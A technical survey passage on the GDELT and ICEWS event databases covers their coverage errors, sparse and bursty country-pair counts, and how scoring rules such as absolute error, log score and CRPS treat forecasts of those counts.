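News services agree fairly well on which countries get the most coverage. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT with Event Registry, another service that monitors world news, on the first day of each month from March to December 2015. GDELT indexed between 2.26 and 6.43 times as many articles, and only 13,867 of its 63,268 websites also appeared in Event Registry, but the two services ranked countries by number of articles in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.867. The comparison covers articles rather than coded events, but it suggests that a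 country's typical level of coverage is much easier to reproduce than changes in that level over time.

ACLED's *Comparing Conflict Data* (2019) reviews the inclusion rules, coding methods and sources of several collections, including GDELT and ICEWS, and argues that these choices can give drastically different pictures of political violence. It also sets out ACLED's advantages, so a data producer is judging its competitors. Three researchers later published a comparison that used ACLED, their own data set, as the baseline. Öberg (2025), director of the rival Uppsala Conflict Data Program, objects in *Measurement Sophistry* that a test of validity needs reference data that at least approximate the truth, and that the researchers used their own data because they had none. No complete list of the world's political events exists, so every audit relies on an incomplete reference.

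### From protests to pairs of countries

The protest results apply only partly to counts of interactions between countries. Most protests happen inside one country, and ICEWS often can't identify a target for them, so many of these records never enter a country-to-country tensor. A meeting between two foreign ministers is easier to code than a protest, because the participants are well known and their offices announce it. Many news agencies cover summits, which probably means more duplicates. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on the other 19 classes of action and found similar problems.

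Schrodt's paper has the most relevant numbers. It compares ICEWS with an unreleased data set built only from the BBC's Summary of World Broadcasts, for the years 1996 to 2008. Schrodt took the 55 countries involved in 80% of the events, paired them without regard to direction, and correlated the two data sets' weekly counts for each pair. The overall measure weights each pair by its share of events:

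$$r_w = \sum_{i<j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\, r_{ij}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation for countries $i$ and $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of events involving them in the two data sets, and $N$ is the total across all pairs. Typical values were around 0.45. Schrodt found this surprisingly high because ICEWS drew on about 200 sources and the other data set on one, and different programs had coded the two data sets.

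The correlation between the two data sets varied widely by kind of action. Most of the agreement came from public statements, appeals and verbal cooperation. Material conflict counts, which forecasters of war depend on, had the lowest correlation.

Pairs of countries differed just as much. Russia and China had the highest correlation, at 0.76, and one or both of them appeared in 72% of the fifty most correlated pairs. The United States appeared only once, with China, at 0.54. For pairs that rarely appear in the news together, such as Mexico and Saudi Arabia, the correlation was practically zero. Such pairs count for almost nothing under Schrodt's weights, but they count as much as Russia and China in a benchmark that averages over every entry of the tensor.

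Both series could also share an error, so agreement between them does not prove that they are accurate. The weekly correlation of 0.45 for interactions between countries still looks better than the 0.2 to 0.3 for protests, but the designs differ too much for a strict comparison.

### Recoding the news with language models

Language models have made it cheaper to code news a second time and compare the results. Gwak, Park and colleagues (2024) used one to build the WORLDREP data set in *Forecasting Future International Events*. The model lists the important countries in an article, then checks and corrects its list. In an article about a North Korean satellite launch, for example, it at first listed China because debris from failed launches had fallen into the East China Sea. The model then scores each pair of countries from 0 (full cooperation) to 1 (full conflict), or marks the relationship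 as unknown. It scores each pair five times, and the data set uses the average.

A political science professor and several graduates labeled the country pairs in 1,030 articles that GDELT had also coded. WORLDREP's labels matched theirs 77.4% of the time and GDELT's only 30.6%. GDELT's labels matched for 48.8% of the pairs that the experts considered in conflict and 21.0% of those they considered cooperative.

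GDELT has no "unknown" label, so it could not match the experts where they chose it. Random guesses between conflict and cooperation would match about half of the remaining pairs, but GDELT matched fewer, so the cause must be more systematic than careless coding. One possibility is that GDELT codes a single action while the experts judged the relationship in the whole article. Talks about ending a war are a Consult event, which counts as cooperation, but a reader would probably say the two countries are in conflict. GDELT also tended to identify fewer of the important countries in each article.

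Gwak and colleagues also trained six small language models to label country pairs, once on WORLDREP's labels and once on GDELT's, and tested them against the experts on the pairs that were clearly cooperative or hostile. Average accuracy was 85.4% with WORLDREP's labels and 46.9% with GDELT's. WORLDREP is the researchers' own data set, so they have an interest in the result. The test also covers only single articles, so it doesn't show how much better coding would change GDELT's monthly counts for a pair of countries, where errors in individual articles may partly cancel out.

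Coding events with language models still requires filtering. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes using GPT to extract attacks from Colombian news. In a manual review of 514 articles, GPT had named the wrong armed group or missed one in 3.5% of them, and had made errors in the number of victims in 10.3%. These rates are far lower than those found in audits of GDELT, but the researchers had first removed 59,380 articles that described several distinct events, because these were the hardest to code. They assumed that other articles would report the same attacks separately. In a worldwide count of diplomatic events, removing such articles could delete many small countries' only appearances in the news.

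Benchmark builders who still use GDELT have started to clean it. *MIRAI* (2024), a forecasting test for AI agents, keeps only events dated the same day as the article's publication, which removes many reports of older events. It uses the number of distinct news sources that mention an event each day as a sign of credibility, and drops the most detailed action codes, which are more prone to extraction errors. Requiring more sources makes the records more reliable but skews the data further toward events that the world's press favors.

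### The case for noisy counts

Wang and colleagues note that neither GDELT nor ICEWS was designed to remove duplicates, and that modelers have sometimes treated repetition as a sign of an event's importance. A summit reported by a hundred newspapers probably matters more than a courtesy call reported by one. Schrodt thinks this idea has some merit but would add a lot of noise, because coverage also depends on what else happened that day. The *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris drew far more stories than attacks with many more casualties in Nigeria, Iraq and Syria at about the same time.

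Schrodt defends event data mainly by arguing that statistical models can tolerate noise. Analysts who read individual records are horrified by the mistakes, while statisticians expect the model to handle them. Even poor event data, he argues, can distinguish Somalia from Switzerland. Schrodt also mentions an unnamed forecasting project in which models using only structural variables or only event data performed about equally well, and combining the two gained little. Despite their errors, the event data carried roughly the same information about instability as the slow-moving structural variables.

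This defense works best when event counts are the input and the forecast concerns something else, such as whether a rebellion will break out. The model can average over many noisy counts, and its forecasts can be checked against an independent record of rebellions. In most of the benchmarks that machine-learning researchers use, the counts are also the target, so averaging reduces noise in the inputs but the forecasts are still scored against noisy counts.

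### What errors do to a benchmark

A model trained and tested on these counts learns to predict coded news coverage. Some errors in that coverage are regular enough to predict, and predicting them improves the model's score. For example, a model can learn that news agency stories about Washington are widely reprinted, or that GDELT's programs tend to misread certain names, without learning anything about diplomacy.

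Duplicates also raise the variance of the counts relative to their mean. Suppose two countries meet a Poisson-distributed number of times each month, with a mean of 4, and every meeting produces exactly three records. The recorded count then has a mean of 12 and a variance of 36, three times the variance of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. A researcher could mistake this effect of duplicate reporting for bursts in the countries' interactions.

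Irregular recording errors limit how well any forecast can score. Suppose officials of two countries meet ten times in a month. The database records each meeting with probability 0.7 and adds a Poisson-distributed number of duplicates and false records, with a mean of 5. The expected count is $10 \times 0.7 + 5 = 12$, and its variance is $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 + 5 = 7.1$. A forecaster who knew about all ten meetings in advance, and knew the database's exact error rates, would still have a root-mean-square error of about 2.7 records. The same errors also limit scores based on the probability a model gives to the recorded count.

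In this example, a model with an error of 3 could improve only slightly. For real pairs of countries, nobody knows the lowest achievable error, because measuring it would require a hand-coded sample of their events. Schrodt estimated in 2015 that 10,000 test cases, each coded by two people, would cost about $100,000. Without such a sample, a researcher whose new model barely beats the old one can't tell whether the new model is weak or the old one was already close to that limit.

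## Measured properties of the counts that make them hard to model

International interactions would be hard to forecast even if the records had no errors. Most pairs of countries rarely interact, and those that do can go from no contact to a crisis within days. Several studies have measured these properties in GDELT and ICEWS, where uneven news coverage makes them more pronounced.

### Most entries are zero

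Schein and colleagues found that only 0.54% of the entries in their monthly ICEWS tensor for 1995 to 2012, about 1.5 million counts, are non-zero. Their GDELT tensor for 1990 to 2007 is denser, at 1.6%, because GDELT recorded 26 million events in 18 years and ICEWS recorded six million. Dividing events by non-zero entries gives an average non-zero count of about 4 in ICEWS and 7.5 in GDELT.

A model that forecast zero everywhere in the ICEWS tensor would be right for 99.46% of entries but miss every event. Many of these zeros are also ambiguous, because they can result from gaps in coverage and coding as well as from a real lack of interaction.

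Researchers can avoid most zeros by dropping most countries. Manente, Alfò and D'Angelo (2026), in *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views*, kept the 45 countries with the most GDELT events and sorted actions into the four broad groups. Their monthly counts from March 2015 to August 2026 average more than 50 per entry. *Structural Analysis of a Dynamic Multilayer Network via Matrix Autoregressive Models* (2026) keeps 25 of the 248 countries in its ICEWS data. A good forecast for these countries does not show that the model would work for the other 200 or so.

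### The variance far exceeds the mean

Schein and colleagues measured a variance-to-mean ratio of 57 for the non-zero counts in ICEWS and 100 for those in GDELT. A Poisson distribution has a ratio of 1. The non-zero ICEWS counts average about 4, so their standard deviation is about 15, compared with 2 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Including the zeros would raise the ICEWS ratio to about 61.

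Most non-zero counts are small and a few are very large. *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer* uses weekly GDELT counts for Middle Eastern provinces, in which the median non-zero count is 3 and the 99th percentile is above 120.

Suppose that Arvia acts toward Belmar twice a month on average, with a variance of 114, so that the variance-to-mean ratio is 57, as in ICEWS. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the probability of 20 or more events in a month is about one in 15 trillion. A single such month would be overwhelming evidence against the Poisson model, but with a variance of 114, such months would occur fairly often.

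The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It lets the rate vary from month to month instead of fixing it at 2. Each month's rate $\lambda$ comes from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers, with mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $r$. The count then follows a Poisson distribution with that rate. The variance of the count is the average Poisson variance plus the variance of the rate itself:

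$$\text{Var}(y) = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{r}.$$

A small $r$ means a rate that varies wildly, and as $r$ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. For Arvia and Belmar, $114 = 2 + 4/r$, so $r = 4/112$, or about 0.036. The probability of an empty month is

$$P(y = 0) = \left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r} = \left(\frac{1}{57}\right)^{0.036} \approx 0.87.$$

Under the model, about 87% of months therefore have no events, compared with 14% under the Poisson distribution. The remaining 13% average about 15 events each. About 3% of months have 20 or more events, or roughly one month every three years.

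Some models also treat zeros separately. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* uses a zero-inflated negative binomial for any series in which at least 65% of the training counts are zero. With some probability this distribution produces a zero outright, and otherwise it draws an ordinary negative binomial count, which may also be zero. Arvia and Belmar would meet the 65% threshold, although the plain negative binomial already predicts 87% zeros for them. Zero inflation would be better justified when a series has more zeros than the plain negative binomial predicts.

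Manente and colleagues use a hurdle model. One probability determines whether a pair of countries has any events, and a zero-truncated negative binomial determines how many. The first probability is the same for every pair in a given month and action group, so the model gives the United States and China the same chance of having any contact as every other pair. This simplification is tolerable for 45 countries that interact often, but it would fail badly in a tensor of 249 countries.

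### A few countries supply much of the data

In *Bayesian Poisson Tucker Decomposition for Learning the Structure of International Relations*, Schein, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that entries involving the fifteen most active countries (6% of the 233 in their GDELT data) account for 30% of the events. Of these entries, 40% are non-zero, and the non-zero counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of 220. For the other countries, 0.7% of entries are non-zero and the ratio is 26.

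Schein and colleagues (2015) found the same contrast in both databases. They ranked countries by activity and measured the counts in the held-out test months.

| Entries | ICEWS: non-zero | ICEWS: variance-to-mean ratio | GDELT: non-zero | GDELT: variance-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 25 most active countries | 12.2% | 106 | 26.4% | 180 |
| All remaining entries | 0.21% | 8.6 | 0.60% | 20 |
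| Among the 100 most active countries | 2.6% | 63 | 5.9% | 112 |
| All remaining entries | 0.04% | 4.5 | 0.15% | 9.9 |

The part of the data with the most events is also the most dispersed, and a few conflicts can dominate it. In July 2002, GDELT's three highest threat counts were for threats by Israel toward Palestine, by Palestine toward Israel, and by the United States toward Iraq.

Concentration also inflates the ratios of 57 and 100, because they pool pairs of countries with very different levels of activity. If half of the entries are Poisson counts with mean 1 and half are Poisson counts with mean 100, the pooled mean is 50.5 and the pooled variance is about 2,501. The variance-to-mean ratio is then nearly 50, although each series has a ratio of 1. A model that learns each pair's usual level removes this part of the dispersion, but it must still handle the variance of each pair's counts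 around that level. The published ratios don't separate these two sources of dispersion.

### Counts jump between time steps

The variance of a series ignores the order of its values. The counts 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and the counts 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 have the same mean and variance, but a forecaster who expects each month to repeat the last will do much better on the first series. Schein, Zhou and Wallach (2016), in *Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems*, measured this jumpiness with a burstiness score. For a pair of countries $v$ observed over $T$ time steps, the score is

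$$B_v = \frac{1}{\bar{y}_v} \cdot \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_{v,t} - y_{v,t-1}|}{T-1},$$

where $y_{v,t}$ is the pair's count in step $t$ and $\bar{y}_v$ is its average count. It is the average change from one step to the next, as a multiple of the mean. The first series above scores 0.4 and the second scores 2.

Averaged over pairs, the typical change in count between time steps was 1.27 times the average count in GDELT and 1.10 times in ICEWS. The same ratio was only 0.33 for the yearly frequencies of words in papers from a machine-learning conference, because research topics rise and fall gradually. The gap between GDELT and ICEWS is weak evidence of a difference between the databases themselves, because the GDELT counts were daily and kept the direction of each action, while the ICEWS counts covered three days and pooled the two directions. Longer steps and pooling both smooth a series.

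The score can also be high for sparse series that have no bursts. In a long series it can't exceed about 2, and a pair gets close to that limit if its active days are all separated by empty ones. Schein and colleagues dropped pairs with fewer than 25 events in a matrix. A pair with exactly 25 events, scattered at random over the 365 days of a year, would score about 1.9 with no bursts. A pair averaging ten events a day at a steady rate would score only 0.35. A score of 1.27 is therefore strong evidence of bursts for a busy pair, but not for a quiet one.

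*Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* plots monthly ICEWS counts for Israel and the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Korea, and the United States and China. The three pairs have comparable totals over 28 years but very different histories. A model that learned only each pair's average would forecast all three in much the same way. Across the data, some pairs' counts begin abruptly, others have recurrent bursts, and others drift gradually.

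### Pairs of countries depend on one another

Political scientists have traditionally studied relations between countries using regressions with one row for each pair of countries in each period. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) notes that many studies have used virtually the same design since the 1980s. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the rows to get the probability of the whole data set, which is valid only if the rows are independent given the explanatory variables. *A Critique of Dyadic Design* (2015) argues that such independence is hard to imagine anywhere in international relations.

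The simplest violation is reciprocity, as countries tend to answer cooperation with cooperation. *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* measures it as

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |E_{ij} - E_{ji}|}{\sum_{i<j} (E_{ij} + E_{ji})},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the total number of events from country $i$ to country $j$. If Arvia acts 100 times toward Belmar and Belmar 80 times toward Arvia, the score is $1 - 20/180$, or 0.89. For cooperative ICEWS events among 60 large economies from 1995 to 2022, the 6.6% imbalance between directions gives a score of 0.934, and the logarithms of the counts in the two directions have a correlation of 0.987.

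These figures use totals for the whole period, so they don't show that one country's actions match the other's month by month. They also leave out conflict. Schein and colleagues used their Tucker model and found symmetric patterns for consultation but asymmetric ones for more hostile actions.

Pairs that share a country also depend on each other. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) uses the Second World War as an example. Treating pairs as independent would mean that Germany's conflict with Poland had nothing to do with its conflict with Britain, but Britain declared war because Germany invaded Poland. Some researchers allow for correlation within each pair. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) points out that this is incomplete, because it links Japan's exports to the United States with American exports to Japan but not with Japan's exports to Canada.

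Counts for two pairs of countries can rise and fall together even when the pairs have no country in common. When two alliances confront each other, relations between France and Belarus may worsen along with those between Poland and Russia. *Inference in Linear Dyadic Data Models with Network Spillovers* (2022) extends the usual corrections to such indirect links. In *Poisson-Randomized Gamma Dynamical Systems* (2019), Schein, Linderman and colleagues list coalitions and bursts among the patterns that violate the assumptions of traditional regressions.

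Ignoring the dependence makes a regression's standard errors too small, so chance patterns can look like real effects. Suppose a researcher averages $n$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

With 100 pairs and a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9, so the true standard error is 3.3 times the one that assumes independence. The 100 pairs carry as much information as about nine independent ones.

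Dependence between pairs is also useful, since news about one pair can improve the forecast for another. Manente and colleagues fitted a model in which the pattern of relations can switch between a few recurring forms, separately for each of the four groups of actions. In October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, the pattern switched in all four groups. The expected count under the new pattern was 2.7 times that under the previous one for Israel and Lebanon, and 3.6 times for Israel and Iran. A model that forecasts each pair from its own past would have to detect these changes separately for each pair.

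One crisis can raise hundreds of entries at once, so a test month with a million entries provides far fewer than a million independent checks. This dependence weakens a benchmark that tests forecasts on only a few months.

### The volume of news changes

As GDELT adds sources, its counts rise for nearly all pairs of countries. A model trained on early years will then forecast counts that are too low for later years, or treat the growth as rising diplomatic activity. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* also warns of changes in annotation and language, which can resemble real changes in events.

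One remedy is to divide each count by the total number of events in the period. If a pair's count rises from 10 to 20 while the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000, its share stays at 1%, which removes the artificial growth. But if a war elsewhere then adds 2,000 events, the pair's share falls to 0.5% even though its own relations haven't changed.

Dividing by a total also hides differences in precision. One event out of 100 and 100 out of 10,000 are both 1%, but the second share is a far more precise measurement. Division also can't undo the effect of growth on the number of zeros. If better coverage doubles a pair's mean from 0.1 to 0.2 events a month, the share of months with no events under a Poisson model falls from 90% to 82%, and the new non-zero counts stay non-zero after division.

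The Poisson-gamma dynamical system of Schein and colleagues leaves the counts as they are and multiplies every expected count in time step $t$ by a scale factor $\delta^{(t)}$. This accounts for both precision and zeros, because a larger factor makes an empty month less likely. But a forecaster also has to predict next month's factor. In their experiments, Schein and colleagues held the factor constant within each data set, each of which covered only one year of GDELT or three years of ICEWS.

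Neither remedy works when coverage grows unevenly. If GDELT adds a hundred Nigerian newspapers, Nigeria's counts rise much more than Japan's, and a single correction per month can't fix both. A scale factor also doesn't fix duplicates, because they raise the variance faster than the mean, while in a Poisson model with a scale factor the two rise together.

Real changes in relations cause the same difficulty. In the GDELT counts that Manente and colleagues analyzed, a change of pattern mostly moves events from some pairs of countries to others instead of raising the counts for all pairs. At fixed levels of overall activity, the expected count for Russia and Ukraine is about four times as high in the second pattern as in the first, which prevailed until 2019. The second pattern began to appear in early 2020, when the pandemic was changing both international contacts and the news coverage of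 them, so the counts alone can't show how much of the shift was diplomatic.

### The length of the time step changes every property

The next table shows an invented pair whose events occur at a constant Poisson rate of 24 a year. The rows differ only in the length of the time step.

| Time step | Average count | Empty steps | Expected burstiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.07 | 94% | 1.9 |
| Week | 0.46 | 63% | 1.4 |
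| Month | 2 | 14% | 0.77 |
| Year | 24 | Almost none | 0.23 |

The variance-to-mean ratio is 1 in every row because the events are independent. In real data, a busy week often follows another busy week, so the ratio grows with the length of the time step. If $n$ steps have the same mean and variance, and their counts have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, summing them multiplies the ratio by $1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}$. For example, weekly counts with a ratio of 4 and an average correlation of 0.5 become four-week counts with a ratio of 10. Ratios from studies with different time steps are therefore not directly comparable.

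Longer time steps also make it harder to tell when the number of news sources grew, because a jump in the middle of a month blends into that month's total. They also hide who acted first. If Belmar answers Arvia's threats within three days, daily counts show the reply after the threats, but monthly counts usually put both in the same month, so reciprocity looks like simultaneous movement.

*Timing Is Everything* (2025) simulates two sides that each react only to the other's previous action, adds up the actions by calendar period, and fits a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of all of them. The fitted model does not recover the true reactions, and it shows statistically significant effects many periods into the future, although no simulated actor looked back further than one action. The paper also finds signs of this distortion in data on the Israeli–Gazan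 conflict, probably because some military actions last several days.

The problem is old. Freeman, in *Systematic sampling, temporal aggregation, and the study of political relationships*, illustrated it with the debate about superpower rivalry, and Shellman, in *Time Series Intervals and Statistical Inference*, complained that political scientists largely ignored it.

Very short time steps are also a poor choice because nearly all their counts are zero. *The effect of temporal aggregation level in social network monitoring* finds that, in simulated social networks, long steps make unusual activity much harder to detect within a given time, but moderate aggregation can make it stand out more clearly. Replacing each pair's count with a yes or no can also lose a good deal of information.

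The best time step depends on how fast events unfold. In the Iraq–Kuwait crisis of 1990, monthly counts put Iraq's late-July warnings in one step and the 2 August invasion in the next. If the crisis had begun two weeks earlier, both would have fallen in July, and a monthly model would have had no warning in an earlier month to learn from.

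## How forecasts of counts are scored

A model's score on GDELT or ICEWS depends partly on which counts the researcher withholds from it and partly on the formula that combines its errors. Some common choices improve a model's score for reasons that have little to do with forecasting.

### What the model can see

In every test, researchers hide some of the counts, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden values.

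In a smoothing test, the researcher hides a month, such as June, and the model predicts it from the months on both sides. If a war broke out in June, the July counts reflect it, so the model only has to interpolate. This is a sensible test of how well a model fills gaps, such as the two weeks missing from GDELT's 2025 files, but it doesn't test forecasting, because a forecast made in May can't use July's data.

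In a forecasting test, the researcher hides November and December, and the model sees nothing after October.

A partly observed test hides some of a month's counts from the model and shows it the rest. The researcher might hide December's counts among the most active countries but leave the rest of December visible. The model learns patterns of which countries tend to act together from earlier months, uses the visible counts to estimate how active each pattern is in December, and then estimates the hidden counts. For October 2023, a model given the surge in counts between Israel and Lebanon could raise its estimate for Israel and Iran. This isn't a forecast either, even if the test month comes after all the training months, because a forecaster has none of the counts for the month being predicted.

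Studies often report smoothing and forecasting results together. Schein and colleagues tested their Poisson-gamma dynamical system by holding out six scattered time steps in each matrix for smoothing and the last two for forecasting. Each step was one day in GDELT and three days in ICEWS, so the longest forecasts were two days ahead in GDELT and six days ahead in ICEWS.

Each matrix ran to the end of a calendar year, so every forecast was for the last days of December. The forecasting scores come from a total of ten days of GDELT and eighteen of ICEWS. In both data sets, the model's absolute error was lower for forecasting than for smoothing, although forecasting should be harder. Fewer interactions during the holiday week would explain the lower error.

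### Moving the forecast date

Rolling-origin evaluation makes a model's score depend less on any one test period. The origin is the last date of data available to the model. The researcher fits the model to data up to that date, forecasts the following months, records the errors, then moves the origin forward and repeats these steps.

In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) forecast deaths in armed conflict across Africa and the Middle East from six origins. They used data through October 2017 to forecast 2018, then moved forward a year at a time, ending with data through October 2022 to forecast 2023. They left out the November and December before each forecast year because real conflict data arrive with a delay.

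Mittermaier and colleagues trained a separate model for each distance into the future, from 3 to 14 months. The model that forecasts December 2018 from October 2017 can only be trained on examples that start in August 2016 or earlier, because the outcome 14 months after any later month was still unknown in October 2017. Including later examples would leak future counts into the training set. They also chose the models' settings once, using only data from before the first test year.

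### Errors of a single number

Many studies reduce each forecast to one number, $\hat{y}$, and compare it with the recorded count $y$. Over $N$ hidden entries, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean relative error (MRE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |y_n - \hat{y}_n|, \qquad \text{MRE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|y_n - \hat{y}_n|}{1 + y_n}.$$

Adding 1 to the denominator of a relative error avoids division by zero when the true count is zero. The mean squared error averages $(y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2$. The error on non-zero entries is the mean absolute error computed only where $y_n > 0$. Some studies also report the share of true zeros for which the model forecast more than 0.5.

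Relative error penalizes forecasts that are too high much more than forecasts that are too low. Forecasting 0 when the count is 100 gives an error of 100/101, or 0.99, while forecasting 100 when the count is 0 gives an error of 100. Schein and colleagues consider relative error a natural choice for bursty data because it penalizes models that keep forecasting high counts after a burst has ended. But it penalizes missing the burst only lightly, since the error for a forecast of zero stays below 1 however large the count.

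Suppose next month's count will be 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6. The table shows the expected error of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Relative error | Squared error | Absolute error if the count is not zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | **0.55** | 60 | 10 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.62 | **24** | 4 |
| 10 | **4.0** | 4.00 | 40 | **0** |

If a count has a 0.4 probability of being 0 and a 0.6 probability of being 10, the best forecast depends on the error measure. For a forecast $x$ between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is $0.4x + 0.6(10 - x) = 6 - 0.2x$, which is lowest at $x = 10$. Relative error divides the absolute error by the actual count plus one, so its expected value is $0.4x + 0.6(10 - x)/11$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. Forecasting 10 would have a lower expected relative error than forecasting 0 only if the probability of a 10 exceeded 11/12.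 Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 6, which is not a possible count.

Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. The forecast that minimizes expected relative error is the median of a different distribution, made by dividing the probability of each outcome $y$ by $1 + y$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, this distribution gives 0 a probability of 0.88, so its median is 0.

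*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) works through similar cases. When the squared error is divided by $y^2$, the best forecast is $E[1/Y]/E[1/Y^2]$. For a count that is equally likely to be 1 or 10, that forecast is about 1.1, although the mean is 5.5.

### When every model reports its mean

Bayesian models of counts produce many samples of each entry's expected value. Schein and colleagues average the predictions over these samples. The average estimates the mean of the forecast distribution, which is the best forecast under squared error but often not under absolute or relative error.

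Suppose three models forecast the entry above and each reports its mean. The first gives a count of 10 the correct probability, 0.6, and reports 6. The second gives it a probability of 0.2 and reports 2. The third gives it a probability of 1 and reports 10. The model that reports 2 has a lower expected relative error than the correct model (1.24 against 2.62), and the model that reports 10 has a lower expected absolute error (4.0 against 4.8). The correct model scores best only on expected squared error, with 24 against 40 for each of the others.

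A model may therefore have a lower relative error than its rivals only because its forecasts are lower. The problem is worst for sparse, bursty pairs, whose mean and median are far apart. For the pair in the previous section that averages two events a month with a variance of 114, forecasting the true mean every month gives an absolute error of about 3.5, while forecasting zero gives 2. For busy pairs with steady counts, the mean and median are nearly equal, so the choice between them matters much less.

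A researcher who wants to use absolute error can take the median of the counts already simulated from each model as the forecast. For reported means, squared error is safer, though a few very large counts can dominate it. Stephan Kolassa argues in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (2016) that absolute error and its scaled variants are inherently unsuitable for counts, and recommends scoring the whole distribution.

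### Scoring the whole distribution

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(P, y)$ to a forecast distribution $P$ when the count turns out to be $y$. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that the count follows the distribution $Q$ can't expect a lower penalty by reporting anything else:

$$E_{y \sim Q}[S(Q, y)] \le E_{y \sim Q}[S(P, y)] \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $P = Q$. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this definition with the sign reversed because it treats scores as rewards.

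The information rate is the average negative log probability of the hidden counts. In their later work on Poisson-randomized gamma dynamical systems, Schein and colleagues compute it from $M$ samples of each entry's Poisson mean $\mu$:

$$R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{Pois}\left(y_n; \mu_n^{(m)}\right)\right].$$

The information rate, $R$, is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The inverse perplexity, $e^{-R}$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the hidden counts. Higher values are better, and the two measures rank models in the same order when the models are scored on the same entries.

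The log score must average the probabilities from the model's samples before taking the logarithm. Suppose two samples give means of 1 and 11 for an entry whose observed count is 0. Averaging the two Poisson probabilities gives 0.18, but a Poisson distribution with the average mean, 6, gives 0.0025. Averaging the means discards the model's uncertainty about the rate, which makes the model look worse than it is on bursty data.

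The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes account of how far the forecast was from the outcome. For counts, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \sum_{x=0}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2,$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a count of at most $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the correct forecast has $F(x) = 0.4$ for $x$ from 0 to 9 and 1 from there on. If the count is 0, each of the ten terms is $0.6^2$ and the score is 3.6. If it is 10, each term is $0.4^2$ and the score is 1.6. The expected score is 2.4.

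| Forecast distribution | Information rate | Inverse perplexity | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| Poisson with mean 6 | 4.31 | 0.013 | 3.5 |
| 10 with certainty | Infinite | 0 | 4.0 |

The first two forecasts have the same mean, so any error measure applied to the mean would give them the same score. The CRPS equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number, so the third row has the same 4.0 as the earlier table.

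| Score | What it rewards | Proper when models report means? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Median | No |
| Relative error | Median after dividing each probability by $1 + y$ | No |
| Squared error | Mean | Yes, but not strictly |
| Error on non-zero entries | Median of the non-zero outcomes | No |
| Information rate | Whole distribution | Strictly proper; needs the distribution |
| CRPS | Whole distribution | Strictly proper; needs the distribution |

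Measuring error only on non-zero entries rewards models for ignoring the chance that no events occur. If a pair of countries has a 5% chance of ten events each month and otherwise has none, a model minimizes this error by forecasting 10 every month.

The information rate scores each entry separately, so a model gets no credit for forecasting that several pairs will surge together. It also becomes infinite if the model gave zero probability to even one observed count, which happens easily when a forecast consists of a limited number of simulated counts.

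Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, faced the second problem when they designed a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict. VIEWS is a conflict early-warning project by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, and Mittermaier and colleagues built their models for this contest. The organizers sorted each entrant's simulated counts into 11 ranges, from 0 to more than 1,000, and added one artificial count to each range. This limits the log score's penalty for a wrong forecast to about 10 points. Hegre and colleagues admit that it also makes the log score improper, since entrants could improve their scores by shifting some simulated counts toward the most likely range. They made the CRPS the main measure.

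The interval score for a 90% prediction interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 0 to 8 scores 8 if the count is 5 and 88 if it is 12.

### Averaging over a mostly empty tensor

Because so few entries of the monthly ICEWS tensor are non-zero, forecasting zero everywhere gives an MAE of only about 0.02. Forecasting the true average, also about 0.02, for every entry doubles the MAE to 0.04. This forecast is slightly closer on the non-zero entries, but it adds an error of about 0.02 on each of the hundreds of millions of zeros.

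The information rate gives more weight to nonzero entries than absolute error does. If five of 1,000 entries are 4 and the rest are 0, and each gets a Poisson forecast with mean 0.02, the five nonzero entries account for half of the total absolute error but 83% of the total log penalty. Forecasting zero for every entry with certainty would make the log penalty infinite.

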